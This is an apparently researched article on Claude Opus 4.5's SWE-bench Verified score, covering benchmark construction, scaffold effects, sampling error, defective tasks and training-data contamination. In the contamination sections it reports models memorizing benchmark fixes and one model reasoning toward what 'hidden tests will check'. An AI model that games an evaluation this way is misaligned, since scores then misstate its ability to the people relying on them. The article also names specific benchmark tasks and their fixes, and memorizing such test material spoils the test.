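# Claude Opus 4.5 and the 80% mark on SWE-bench Verified

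## The test, the 80.9% result and how it was obtained

Claude Opus 4.5 is a large language model that the AI company Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. Anthropic reported that the model solved 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Nobody had reported a score above 80% before for a model that gets one attempt at each task. OpenAI had published the benchmark in August 2024, and by late 2025 companies routinely reported a score on it when they announced a new model that could write code.

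### One task from start to finish

The 12 projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where programmers store software and discuss changes to it. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature writes an issue. A programmer answers with a pull request, a proposed set of edits, and the project's maintainers merge the edits if they approve of them.

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into a benchmark. They collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the fixes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, and the human fix changes 33 lines, so much of the work is finding where to make the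 change.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy's `kernS` function turns typed text into a formula. When a user gave it `(2*x)/(x-1)`, it crashed with the message that the variable `kern` was "referenced before assignment", meaning the code tried to read a value it had never set. The issue contains little more than that message and the few lines of code that trigger the crash.

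The model receives the issue and a copy of SymPy from before the fix. A program called the scaffold gives it tools, usually a command line and often a file editor. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits. For the `kernS` bug, the model could sensibly find the function, run the user's example to see the crash, change the code so that it no longer reads `kern` when `kern` has no value, and run the example again. The resulting edits are the model's patch.

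The model has no access to the tests that grade its patch. For this task, the human programmer had added a test that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns `2*x/(x-1)`. It fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, so it is a fail-to-pass test. The grading program also runs pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after the human fix, to catch a patch that fixes `kernS` but breaks something else. The patch must pass every test of both kinds, but it need not resemble the human one. The score is the percentage of tasks on which all tests pass.

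In 2023 the best model Jimenez and colleagues tried, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It had no tools. The researchers ran a keyword search over the project, put the files it found into the prompt and asked for a patch in a single response. Even when they supplied exactly the files the human programmer had edited, Claude 2 solved only 4.8%.

### How 1,699 tasks became 500

Flaws in the benchmark caused some of those failures. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue describes a function that ignores one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, the code must give a deprecation warning with one exact wording, which the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model cannot see.

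To remove such cases, OpenAI had 93 software developers who knew Python review a random sample of 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Three reviewers graded each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or higher on either question or flagged another major problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% in all.

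That leaves roughly 540. OpenAI kept as many as it could of the tasks that reviewers expected to take over an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500. The set still leans towards small tasks. Reviewers estimated that 196 would take an experienced developer under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. The set also leans towards one project, the web framework Django. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 231 tasks from Django, 75 from SymPy and one from Flask.

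OpenAI's GPT-4o, in the best scaffold of the time, solved 33.2% of the new set against 16% of the old one. (The review did not catch everything. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes defective tasks among the 500, and evidence that models had seen some of them in training.)

### The scores of November 2025

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical document released with Opus 4.5, lists these figures for the model and its closest competitors. The last column converts them into numbers of tasks.

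| Model | Developer | Score | Tasks out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 80.9% | 404.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 77.9% | 389.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 77.2% | 386 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 76.3% | 381.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 76.2% | 381 |

Scores that work out to half a task are a sign of averaging, since a single run over 500 tasks can only give a multiple of 0.2%. Anthropic averaged five trials for Opus 4.5, or 2,500 attempts, so 80.9% means that 2,022 or 2,023 succeeded. The model submitted one patch per task in each trial, and every failure counted, so the score does not come from picking the best attempts.

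Anthropic gave the model a context window of 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is the amount of text it can work with at once. It also switched off extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it responds. With thinking on and a budget of 64,000 tokens for it, the model scored 80.6%. The headline 80.9% is the higher of the two scores, but the difference is only a task and a half, too small to be meaningful.

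Another setting, called effort, controls how many tokens the model uses overall. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model at medium effort matches Sonnet 4.5's best score with 76% fewer output tokens, and at the highest effort beats it by 4.3 points with 48% fewer. The scores in the table are 3.7 points apart, so the effort comparison presumably comes from other runs.

Competing models were tested under different conditions. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), published five days before Opus 4.5 was released, reports the model's 77.9% score at "extra high" reasoning effort with compaction enabled, which lets the model prune its own working history as the context window fills up. Willison noted at the time that the same model scored 76.5% at the ordinary "high" level, which would have put it behind Sonnet 4.5. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1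 for developers* (2025), GPT-5.1 ran at high effort in a scaffold with a special tool for applying patches. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic averaged ten trials, allowed 200,000 tokens of thinking, and added a prompt line urging the model to use its tools, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests before trying the problem.

In November 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported results on all 500 tasks. Earlier, OpenAI had tested GPT-5 on 477 of them and Anthropic had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some tasks would not run reliably on their machines.

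### Earlier scores above 80%

Anthropic had published two results above 80% before Opus 4.5. *Introducing Claude 4*, from May 2025, reports 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 79.4% for the larger Claude Opus 4. In September 2025 the company reported 82.0% for Sonnet 4.5, higher than Opus 4.5's 80.9% two months later. The figures for the three earlier models all come from parallel test-time compute, which means spending extra computation on several attempts at the same task and then choosing one.

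Anthropic described the same procedure both times. The model attempts the task several times, producing a patch each time. Anthropic discards the patches that break the visible regression tests, which are already in the project's repository and which any programmer could run. A separate scoring model then rates the remaining patches, and the best-rated one goes to the hidden tests. The choice uses no information from the hidden tests, so this is not cheating, and a company with money to spend could use the same procedure on its own bugs.

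Choosing among several attempts does change what the percentage measures, though. Suppose a model solves a task in 40% of its attempts. Its expected score is 0.4 of a point, whether it makes one attempt or averages five. But the chance that at least one of five independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. A selector that always recognized a correct patch would reach that 92%, and one that chose at random would get 40%. Where a real selector falls in that range depends on how good it is and how many attempts it can choose from, which Anthropic described only as "multiple". Selection doesn't help on tasks that the model never solves.

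Choosing among several attempts raised Sonnet 4's score by 7.5 points, from 72.7% to 80.2%. It added 6.9 points for Opus 4 and 4.8 for Sonnet 4.5, which rose from 77.2% to 82.0%. These higher scores depend on the selector and the compute budget as well as the model, so someone who runs Sonnet 4.5 once on each bug should expect 77.2%. Single-attempt scores therefore need a separate list. Comparing Sonnet 4.5's 82.0% with Opus 4.5's single-attempt 80.9% makes Opus 4.5 look worse, although it scored 3.7 points higher under comparable conditions. Opus 4.5 was the first model to pass 80% only on the single-attempt list.

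### The same scaffold for every model

Even a single-attempt score depends partly on the scaffold. The effect used to be very large. In 2024 OpenAI pointed out that on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 tasks, GPT-4 solved 2.7% with an early scaffold that only retrieved files and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. By 2025 models needed less help, and Anthropic's scaffold for Sonnet 4.5 had just two tools, a command line and an editor that replaces one string of text with another. Scaffolds still matter, however. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that the scores of re-tested models rose significantly after a major upgrade of scaffold, software environments and token limits in February 2026.

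One remedy is to run all models in the same plain scaffold. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* did this with mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line. Opus 4.5 with thinking on solved 76.4% of the tasks, as did Gemini 3 Pro, while Sonnet 4.5 solved 70.0% and GPT-5.1 solved 69.8%. Opus 4.5 averaged $1.05 and a little over five minutes per task. Compared with the figures in Anthropic's table, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.2 points higher, while Opus 4.5 scored 4.5 points lower, GPT-5.1 6.5 lower and Sonnet 4.5 7.2 lower. The thinking mode probably doesn't explain Opus 4.5's lower score, since Anthropic's own run with thinking reached 80.6%.

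Opus 4.5's lead of almost five points over Gemini 3 Pro disappeared when both models had the same tools. Their results were also close when broken down by difficulty. Each solved 88% of the tasks under 15 minutes, and on those of 15 minutes to an hour, Opus 4.5 solved 75% and Gemini 3 Pro 74%. Vals AI did not list the closest competitor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The maintainers of SWE-bench run their own leaderboard with mini-SWE-agent, and Opus 4.5 did better there. Willison reported that it came first in their February 2026 run with 76.8%, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5, both at 75.8%, and its own successor Opus 4.6, at 75.6%. Sonnet 4.5 scored 72.8%, nearly three points more than at Vals AI with a scaffold of the same name. Different versions of the scaffold may partly explain this gap. According to the SWE-bench site, results from releases 1.x and 2.x of mini-SWE-agent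 are not necessarily comparable, because the older releases extract commands from the model's text and the newer ones use a tool-calling interface.

A common scaffold is fair in that it gives every model the same tools, but some models may have trained with richer ones, and Vals AI acknowledges that better scaffolds for a given model may exist. The 76% figures are therefore not necessarily truer than the 80.9%, and the gap does not prove that the higher score came from tuning. Richer tools do not reliably raise scores, either. In Vals AI's later tests, GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% with the bare command line and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports the opposite pattern for OpenAI's models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, where the advantage from using Codex ranged from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5. Opus 4.5 scored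 51.4% on that benchmark in a bare terminal, almost the same as the 51.6% Anthropic had reported. The safest interpretation is that Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% in a setup its developer knew well, and that it scores about four points lower on SWE-bench Verified in a plain one.

### How far luck can move the score

An excess of 0.9 points over 80% is 4.5 tasks out of 500. The lead over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 15 tasks.

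Suppose the 500 tasks are a random sample from a much larger pool of similar issues, and the question is how well the model would do on the whole pool. The standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the pool's, is

√(0.809 × 0.191 / 500) ≈ 0.0176,

or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is roughly twice that in each direction, from 77.5% to 84.3%. A model with a true rate of exactly 80% would score 80.9% or better on about three samples in ten. As a statement about the pool, then, "above 80%" is more likely than not, and that is about all.

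Five trials do not cure this. Imagine a model that always solves the same 404 tasks and always fails the other 96. A hundred trials would give a hundred identical scores, and a fresh set of 500 issues could still come out two points higher or lower. Repetition averages away the luck within a task and leaves the luck in which tasks are on the exam. In symbols, let *p* be the model's chance of solving a given task, which varies from task to task, and let *k* be the number of trials. The variance of the averaged score is

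( Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / *k* ) / 500,

where Var(*p*) is the variation of *p* between tasks and E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is the average luck within one. Only the luck term shrinks as *k* grows. With *k* = 1 the terms add up to 0.809 × 0.191, so the 1.8 points are strictly the error of a single run, and a five-trial average does slightly better.

How much averaging five trials improves on a single run depends on the scatter between runs. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a study of coding agents whose users also edit the code, includes three ordinary runs on SWE-bench Verified for each of nine models, with standard deviations between 0.8 and 3.5 points. Its percentages are all multiples of a sixth of a point, which is consistent with using 200 tasks. If so, the scatter on the full 500 would be roughly 0.5 to 2.2 points. If single runs of Opus 4.5 scatter by one point, five trials lower the standard error from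 1.8 to 1.5 points, and more trials could not lower it below 1.4.

The 500 tasks are not really a random sample of anything very broad. Django supplies 231 of them, so a model that is unusually good at Django's code gains an advantage on nearly half the test, and the error for Python projects in general must be larger than the formula gives. Sampling error doesn't matter if the question is only whether Opus 4.5 solves more than 80% of these 500 tasks, which leaves the variation between runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of one point, a five-run average has a standard error of about 0.45 points, and 80.9% is two standard errors above 80%.

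Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max attempted the same tasks, so only the tasks that one solved and the other failed help show which is better. If Opus 4.5 alone solves *b* tasks and Codex-Max alone solves *c*, the lead is *b* − *c* = 15 tasks, with a standard error of about √(*b* + *c*). A cruder method treats the two scores as coming from separate samples. It gives the difference a standard error of 2.6 points, which is nearly as large as the 3.0-point lead.

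If the two models' successes were independent, they would disagree on about 164 tasks, which again gives a standard error of 2.6 points. Real models find mostly the same tasks easy and the same ones hard, so the number of disagreements should be far smaller. If Opus 4.5 alone solved 25 tasks and Codex-Max alone solved 10, the standard error would be 6 tasks, and the 15-task lead would be two and a half times as large. If those counts were 55 and 40, the standard error would be nearly 10 tasks, and the same lead could well be chance. The lead is significant at the conventional 5% level only if the models disagree on fewer than about 59 tasks. The overall scores don't show how many tasks they disagree on, so checking this requires the results for each task.

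## Defective tasks and the limit of the scale

In an average run, Opus 4.5 failed 95 or 96 of the 500 tasks. But even a perfect programmer would fail a task whose hidden tests reject correct code. On 23 February 2026, three months after the release of Opus 4.5, OpenAI, which had built the benchmark, published an audit reporting that many of the hardest tasks had faults of this kind.

The audit began with 64 runs of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found serious defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow because they required details of the code that a correct fix does not need. In 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide because they checked for behaviour that the task description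 never mentioned. The other 7 (5.1%) had assorted problems.

### One narrow test and one wide one

The task pylint-4551 comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. Pylint includes a tool, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of the classes in a program. In the issue, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. For a variable `a` marked as text, the user wants the diagram to show `a : String`.

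The human programmer's fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the new test file imports that function by name, although the name does not appear in the issue. If a model solves the problem with a function called something else, or without a separate function, Python stops with an error at the import line and runs none of the tests in the file, so the patch fails even if the diagrams are right.

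The example of a wide test, sympy-18199, concerns SymPy's function `nthroot_mod`, which finds whole numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *a* is a multiple of *p*, then *x* = 0 is a solution, but according to the issue, the function omits it. The call `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should return 0 among the roots but doesn't.

The pull request behind this task fixed three issues and also extended the function to values of *p* that are not prime. Its tests cover all three issues. The task description contains only the issue about the missing zero, so a model can fix that issue and still fail. OpenAI reports that this happened often.

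OpenAI said it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of these defects and evidence that models had trained on the tasks. It asked other developers to stop as well and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### A ceiling of 83.6%

The 82 defective tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved the other 418 would score 83.6%. The post does not state this maximum, but it follows from the post's figures.

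That would make Opus 4.5's 80.9% look close to perfect. If the model failed all 82 defective tasks, its 404.5 successes came from the other 418, a success rate of 97%. The ceiling would also explain why progress had slowed. OpenAI noted that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The next models did no better. Anthropic lists 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from early 2026.

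The 97% is the highest figure that the audit allows, though, because a defective task is not always impossible. OpenAI called the 82 tasks "extremely difficult or impossible" without saying how many were which. It also reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If Opus 4.5 also passed 31 of the 82, it solved 373.5 of the other 418, which is 89%. The maximum is also lower with Vals AI's plain scaffold, where Opus 4.5 solved 382 tasks in total and therefore at most 91% of the 418.

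An earlier review, Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Epoch AI, 2025), had found fewer faults. They identified 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions on the public leaderboard had solved, checked 40 by hand, and judged 14 of those (35%) invalid. If the same rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be faulty. If it also held for tasks that only one or two of the five had solved, the figure would be 10%. They estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark, or 25 to 50 tasks, was faulty, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%.

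Most of the disagreement with OpenAI is about how many hard tasks to call defective. If Brand and Denain's 35% held for OpenAI's 138 tasks, 48 would be faulty, or 9.7% of the benchmark, which is within Brand and Denain's own range. Their sample of 40 is small, but if they chose it at random, the 95% interval runs only from about 20% to 50%. They were not lenient either, and marked one task invalid because the issue described a bug with negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. One difference is that OpenAI had at least six people look at each task and followed up every flag, which gives more chances to find a fault.

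In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, assumed that the tests never reject a patch that a project's maintainers would accept. It called this "fairly reasonable", partly because the 2024 reviewers had screened out unfair tests. But OpenAI's audit, published two weeks earlier, suggests that the screening missed quite a lot of them.

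### Scores above the ceiling

Scores rose above the ceiling in April 2026, when Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, scored 87.6% according to Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained*, which cites Anthropic's system card. R&D World (2026) lists two more Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 at 88.6% and Fable 5 at 95.0%. For Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic reported 96.0% and Vals AI measured 97.0%.

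The number of tasks a model failed sets a minimum on how many of the 82 defective tasks it passed. Opus 5 scored 97.0%, which means it failed 15 tasks. Even if all 15 were defective, it passed the other 67 defective tasks. The last column of this table gives the same minimum for the other models.

| Model | Reported | Score | Tasks failed | Defective tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
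| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% | 95.5 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | 80.8% | 96 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | 80.6% | 97 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 93.9% | 30.5 | 51.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 87.6% | 62 | 20 |
| Opus 4.8 | by June 2026 | 88.6% | 57 | 25 |
| Fable 5 | by June 2026 | 95.0% | 25 | 57 |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | 96.0% | 20 | 62 |
| Opus 5 (Vals AI) | September 2026 | 97.0% | 15 | 67 |

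The jump looks more gradual when the scaffold stays the same. Vals AI reports scores of 76.4% for Opus 4.5, 78.2% for Opus 4.6, 82.0% for Opus 4.7, 88.6% for Opus 4.8 and 97.0% for Opus 5. The pause of early 2026 therefore came partly from how Anthropic ran its tests. Nor was 83.6% a limit, since 16 models from eight developers had scored above it at Vals AI by September. Opus 5 also exceeded the highest ceiling that Brand and Denain's estimate allows.

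### How a model passes a defective task

One explanation is that the models memorized the human fixes, which had been public for years before training. A model that has seen pylint's code can reproduce the name `get_annotation` without guessing it. OpenAI interpreted GPT-5.2's 31 surprising successes this way. Anthropic disputes this explanation for its own models. When it removed tasks on which a model's patch looked copied from the human one, Mythos Preview kept a large lead over Opus 4.6. That is decent evidence about the benchmark as a whole, but it doesn't establish whether the models relied on memory in these 82 tasks.

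Another is that the models have become good at guessing what a project's programmers would do. The pylint test imports `get_annotation` on the same line as `get_visibility`, so the name follows a pattern. A model still has to guess the name exactly, put the function in the right file and make it accept the arguments the tests pass. For wide tests, it helps to do more than the issue asks. A model that repairs the missing zero in `nthroot_mod` may notice that the function can't handle non-prime *p* and extend it unprompted. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 at its highest effort settings tends to change more than a task requires, which lowers its score on FrontierCode, a benchmark that penalizes unrequested edits. The same habit could help a model pass sympy-18199.

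Thoroughness can't explain all of Opus 5's passes, since only 26 of the 82 tasks have tests that are too wide. Even if all 15 of its failures were among the 49 tasks with narrow tests, it would still have passed 34 of them.

The audit may also have overstated how hard the tasks were. Reviewers can correctly judge a test to be unfair but still underestimate how often it will be passed. For example, a strong model will often pass a test that rejects half of all correct patches. OpenAI's selection rule allows for such cases, because a task that o3 solved in some of its 64 runs could still be among the 138.

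OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit, offers a partial check on the reviewers. Engineers and AI agents separately examined suspect tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The agents could run the tests and study the surrounding code, which often shows what a vague request means, while the engineers lacked that context. The engineers flagged 34.1% of the benchmark as broken and the agents 27.4%. Most of the gap concerned tests that are too easy, which engineers gave as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and agents in 4.1%. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that engineers exaggerate how many tests are too strict.

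The total scores can't show how much each explanation contributes. Memory and good guesses probably both help models pass the narrow tests, and the 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 had already solved show that "almost impossible" was too strong. But the defects are still real. On a task like pylint-4551, a failure doesn't show that the model's fix was wrong, and a pass may depend on a name that has nothing to do with the bug.

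The later scores also suggest that defective tasks do not account for all of Opus 4.5's failures. In the same scaffold, Opus 5 solved 103 more tasks than Opus 4.5. At most 82 of those can be defective, so at least 21 were tasks in which OpenAI had found no fault.

### The end of the scale

Vals AI groups its results by the estimated time a human would need for each task, which shows where Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.5. The shortest time band has 194 tasks, two fewer than in OpenAI's count.

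| Estimated human time | Tasks | Opus 4.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 88% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 75% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 40% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0% | 100% |

Opus 4.5's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, while Opus 5's barely falls. More than half of the 103 additional tasks are in the band from 15 minutes to an hour, because that band is the largest. The time estimates are rough. Brand and Denain mention that METR had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

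With so few failures left, the benchmark hardly separates the best models any more. The top seven in Vals AI's final table, dated 1 September 2026, score between 95.0% and 97.0%, a spread of ten tasks. Anthropic's and Vals AI's results for Opus 5 differ by five tasks. Other tests still show larger gaps between models. Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are 0.8 points apart in Vals AI's table, but Anthropic lists them at 79.2% and 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long tasks written from scratch, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Opus 5 by 72.7% to 68.8%.

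Price now varies far more than the score. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, solved 96.4% of the tasks at $0.10 per task, while Opus 5 solved three more at $1.29 per task. GLM 5.3 Flash took over an hour on each task but solved 92.0% at $0.02 per task, about a fiftieth of what Opus 4.5 had cost when it solved 76.4%.

Vals AI has since archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models, and Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its results page. Anthropic kept reporting it longer than OpenAI did but gave it less and less prominence. In April it was the top row of the results table for Mythos Preview. In July, the Opus 5 system card gave the 96.0% score in the text but left it out of the summary table, and the text of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* didn't mention the benchmark. The Claude Fable 5.1 system card, published on 1 September, reports scores for SWE-bench Pro, Multilingual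 and Multimodal but not Verified.

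## What the models had already seen

OpenAI's second reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was contamination, the presence of its tasks or solutions in the models' training data. Some contamination is almost unavoidable, because the human fixes were online before the benchmark existed.

### How the fixes get into training data

Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 partly on public web pages up to May 2025, nine months after OpenAI published the 500 tasks. Those pages can include the pull request that shows a fix next to the issue, the project's later source code, which contains the fix unless someone has since rewritten that part, and release notes that describe it. The benchmark's public dataset also includes the reference patches.

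*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) searched for the SWE-bench Verified fixes in The Stack v2, a public training dataset with code from about 7.5 million Python projects, collected up to September 2023. The dataset contained all 12 SWE-bench projects and 78.9% of the fixes. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same check on Opus 4.5, because the company keeps its training data private.

Anthropic does describe three filters that it used to keep test material out:

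- It removed documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test.
- It split every document and every test into overlapping sequences of 20 tokens, and removed documents that shared more than 40% of their sequences with a test.
- It removed documents that contained a canary string, a distinctive marker that some benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can exclude them.

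These filters work better for question-and-answer exams than for SWE-bench. A source file of 5,000 tokens has 4,981 overlapping 20-token sequences. If the file contains a 100-token fix, only 81 of those sequences, or 1.6%, fall entirely within it, so the file stays in the training data. Programmers who wrote issues and release notes years before the benchmark existed had no reason to add a canary string. A model developer also wouldn't want to remove Django's source code from the training data, because the model would then be worse at helping people who use Django.

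Anthropic admits that some test material got through its filters. In its example, a problem from the American mathematics contest AIME, the model's working led to the fraction 27903/32768, and the final step was to add the two numbers, which gives 60,671. The model instead wrote 237, the correct answer. Anthropic found that rephrased contest questions, official solutions and model-written answers had passed the filters. It gave no comparable estimate for SWE-bench.

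### Asking the models what they remember

To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, reference patch and tests, and had up to 15 turns to draw out details. It could change its approach after each answer and even write the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

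All three models reproduced details of some tasks. OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks affected. It published only one example for each model, and the examples differ a lot in strength.

The best example is from Gemini 3 Flash, which produced the fix for a bug in Django's username check when given only the task's ID. Its answer included the new text pattern and the correct line numbers. GPT-5.2 got a short hint about another Django task and recited the condition that the fix adds, `if username is None or password is None`. It put the condition a few lines too early, before Django looks for the username under another name, though OpenAI calls this the exact patch. That version could lock everyone out of a site where people log in with an email address.

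The Opus 4.5 example concerns astropy-13236, a task from the astronomy library Astropy. When a user put a certain kind of array into a table, Astropy automatically converted it into a special column type, and the fix stops this. GPT-5 described the issue to Opus 4.5 and prompted it for the location of the relevant code, the text of the comment above it, and the lines under the comment that the pull request had changed. Opus 4.5 named the right file and function and correctly quoted two lines of comment and four lines of code.

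OpenAI describes the four lines of code as the change that the pull request introduced. But the reference patch adds nothing and deletes seven lines, the six that Opus 4.5 quoted and a blank one. All seven were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and they are in the copy of the project that a model receives for the task.

The example proves that Opus 4.5 had memorized this passage of Astropy, since six lines are too many to guess word for word. It may have learned them from the pull request, which shows deleted lines, or from any older copy of the library. The example doesn't prove that Opus 4.5 knew the fix, because GPT-5's question had already revealed that the conversion was to stop and that the pull request changed these lines. Opus 4.5 added only that the pull request "removed/changed" them. In a real attempt, remembering the lines might let the model skip searching for the right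 file, but it would see the same lines when it opened the file.

In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) retested the task on the next model, Opus 4.6. Song gave the model only the issue text in five separate sessions, and it reasoned its way to five different solutions. In five further runs, none of its patches passed the tests. Song concludes that the task was contaminated for Opus 4.5 but not for Opus 4.6, though a simpler reading is that neither model remembered the fix.

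OpenAI's evidence about `edit_only` is more serious because the model recalled the parameter while solving a task. The tests for django-14725 require a new parameter with that name, which the issue does not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and a plan to implement it because "Hidden tests will check new behavior." OpenAI attributes this knowledge to Django's release notes. A programmer familiar with newer versions of Django could have made the same connection, so the recall isn't necessarily memory of the benchmark, but it can determine whether the patch passes.

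This was one of GPT-5.2's 31 surprising successes. Together they account for 6.2 points of its score, the most that memory could have added on those tasks. OpenAI did not publish a similar count for Opus 4.5.

### From exposure to a higher score

A model that has seen a solution does not necessarily score higher because of it. Let *e* be the share of tasks whose solutions the model has seen, *r*₁ its success rate on those tasks, and *r*₀ the rate it would have reached on the same tasks without having seen them. Contamination then adds

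*e* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

to the score. For SWE-bench Verified, *e* may be close to 100%, but the effect is still zero if the model could have solved every one of those tasks unaided. The difficulty is *r*₀, since nobody can make a finished model forget what it has read. Researchers have to approximate it.

*The SWE-bench Illusion* (2025), an early study by Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, measured models' memory but not its effect on their scores. It asked models which file needed editing without showing them the project's structure. According to Song's summary, models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench projects and up to 53% for outside projects. An issue often contains enough information to locate the file, as the 53% shows. The 23-point gap suggests that models were familiar with the SWE-bench projects, but a model can know where Django keeps its code without knowing any of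 the fixes.

Wu and colleagues estimated how contamination affected the score by comparing contaminated tasks with clean ones. They first fed each model the beginnings of code snippets from a project and counted how often it continued with a rare, hard-to-guess word. Frequent hits mean the project was in the training data. They then counted a task as contaminated if the human fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. On three open models with known training data, the method caught 98% of the contaminated tasks and wrongly flagged no more than about 10% of the clean ones.

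They applied this to leaderboard entries up to October 2025, a month before the release of Opus 4.5. Among the top ten, Claude Sonnet 4 in a scaffold called OpenHands had the largest fall, from 70.4% on all tasks to 62.1% on the clean ones, a relative drop of 11.8%. On tasks of one to four hours, all ten entries had relative drops of at least 20%.

Part of the drop occurs because the clean tasks are harder on average. Of the 174 clean tasks for Sonnet 4, 14% would take a person one to four hours, compared with 8% of the full benchmark. The best Sonnet 4 entry scored 76.8% on all tasks and 70.1% on the clean ones. If it had kept its usual success rate within each time band, the harder mix alone would have lowered its score to 73.4%, about half of the drop. The other 3.3 points amount to about six tasks, which could easily be chance. The result for long tasks is even less certain, because it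 rests on 25 clean tasks or fewer, and two or three more successes would have erased the drop for this entry.

The method may also understate the effect, because it counts a fix as absent if someone later rewrote the code, even though the model may still have read the pull request. But the trend over time looks real. GPT-4's score fell from 22.4% to 12.9% on clean tasks, a relative loss of 42.5%, while the best entry of 2025 lost 5.2%. As models improve, they can solve more of the tasks they might also remember, so memory makes less difference.

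In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the same tasks but disguised the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files, functions and classes, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code around the bug without fixing it. A translation program converted the model's commands and edits back to the original names, so the hidden tests still worked. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over three disguises for each task.

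| Model | Original code | New names only | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Gemini, which attempted only the 300 tasks with the clearest signs of contamination, had the largest drop. The new names caused most of the drop, while rewording the issues made almost no difference. In one Django task, the model took 37 steps with the original code and 217 with the disguised version, but submitted the same patch both times.

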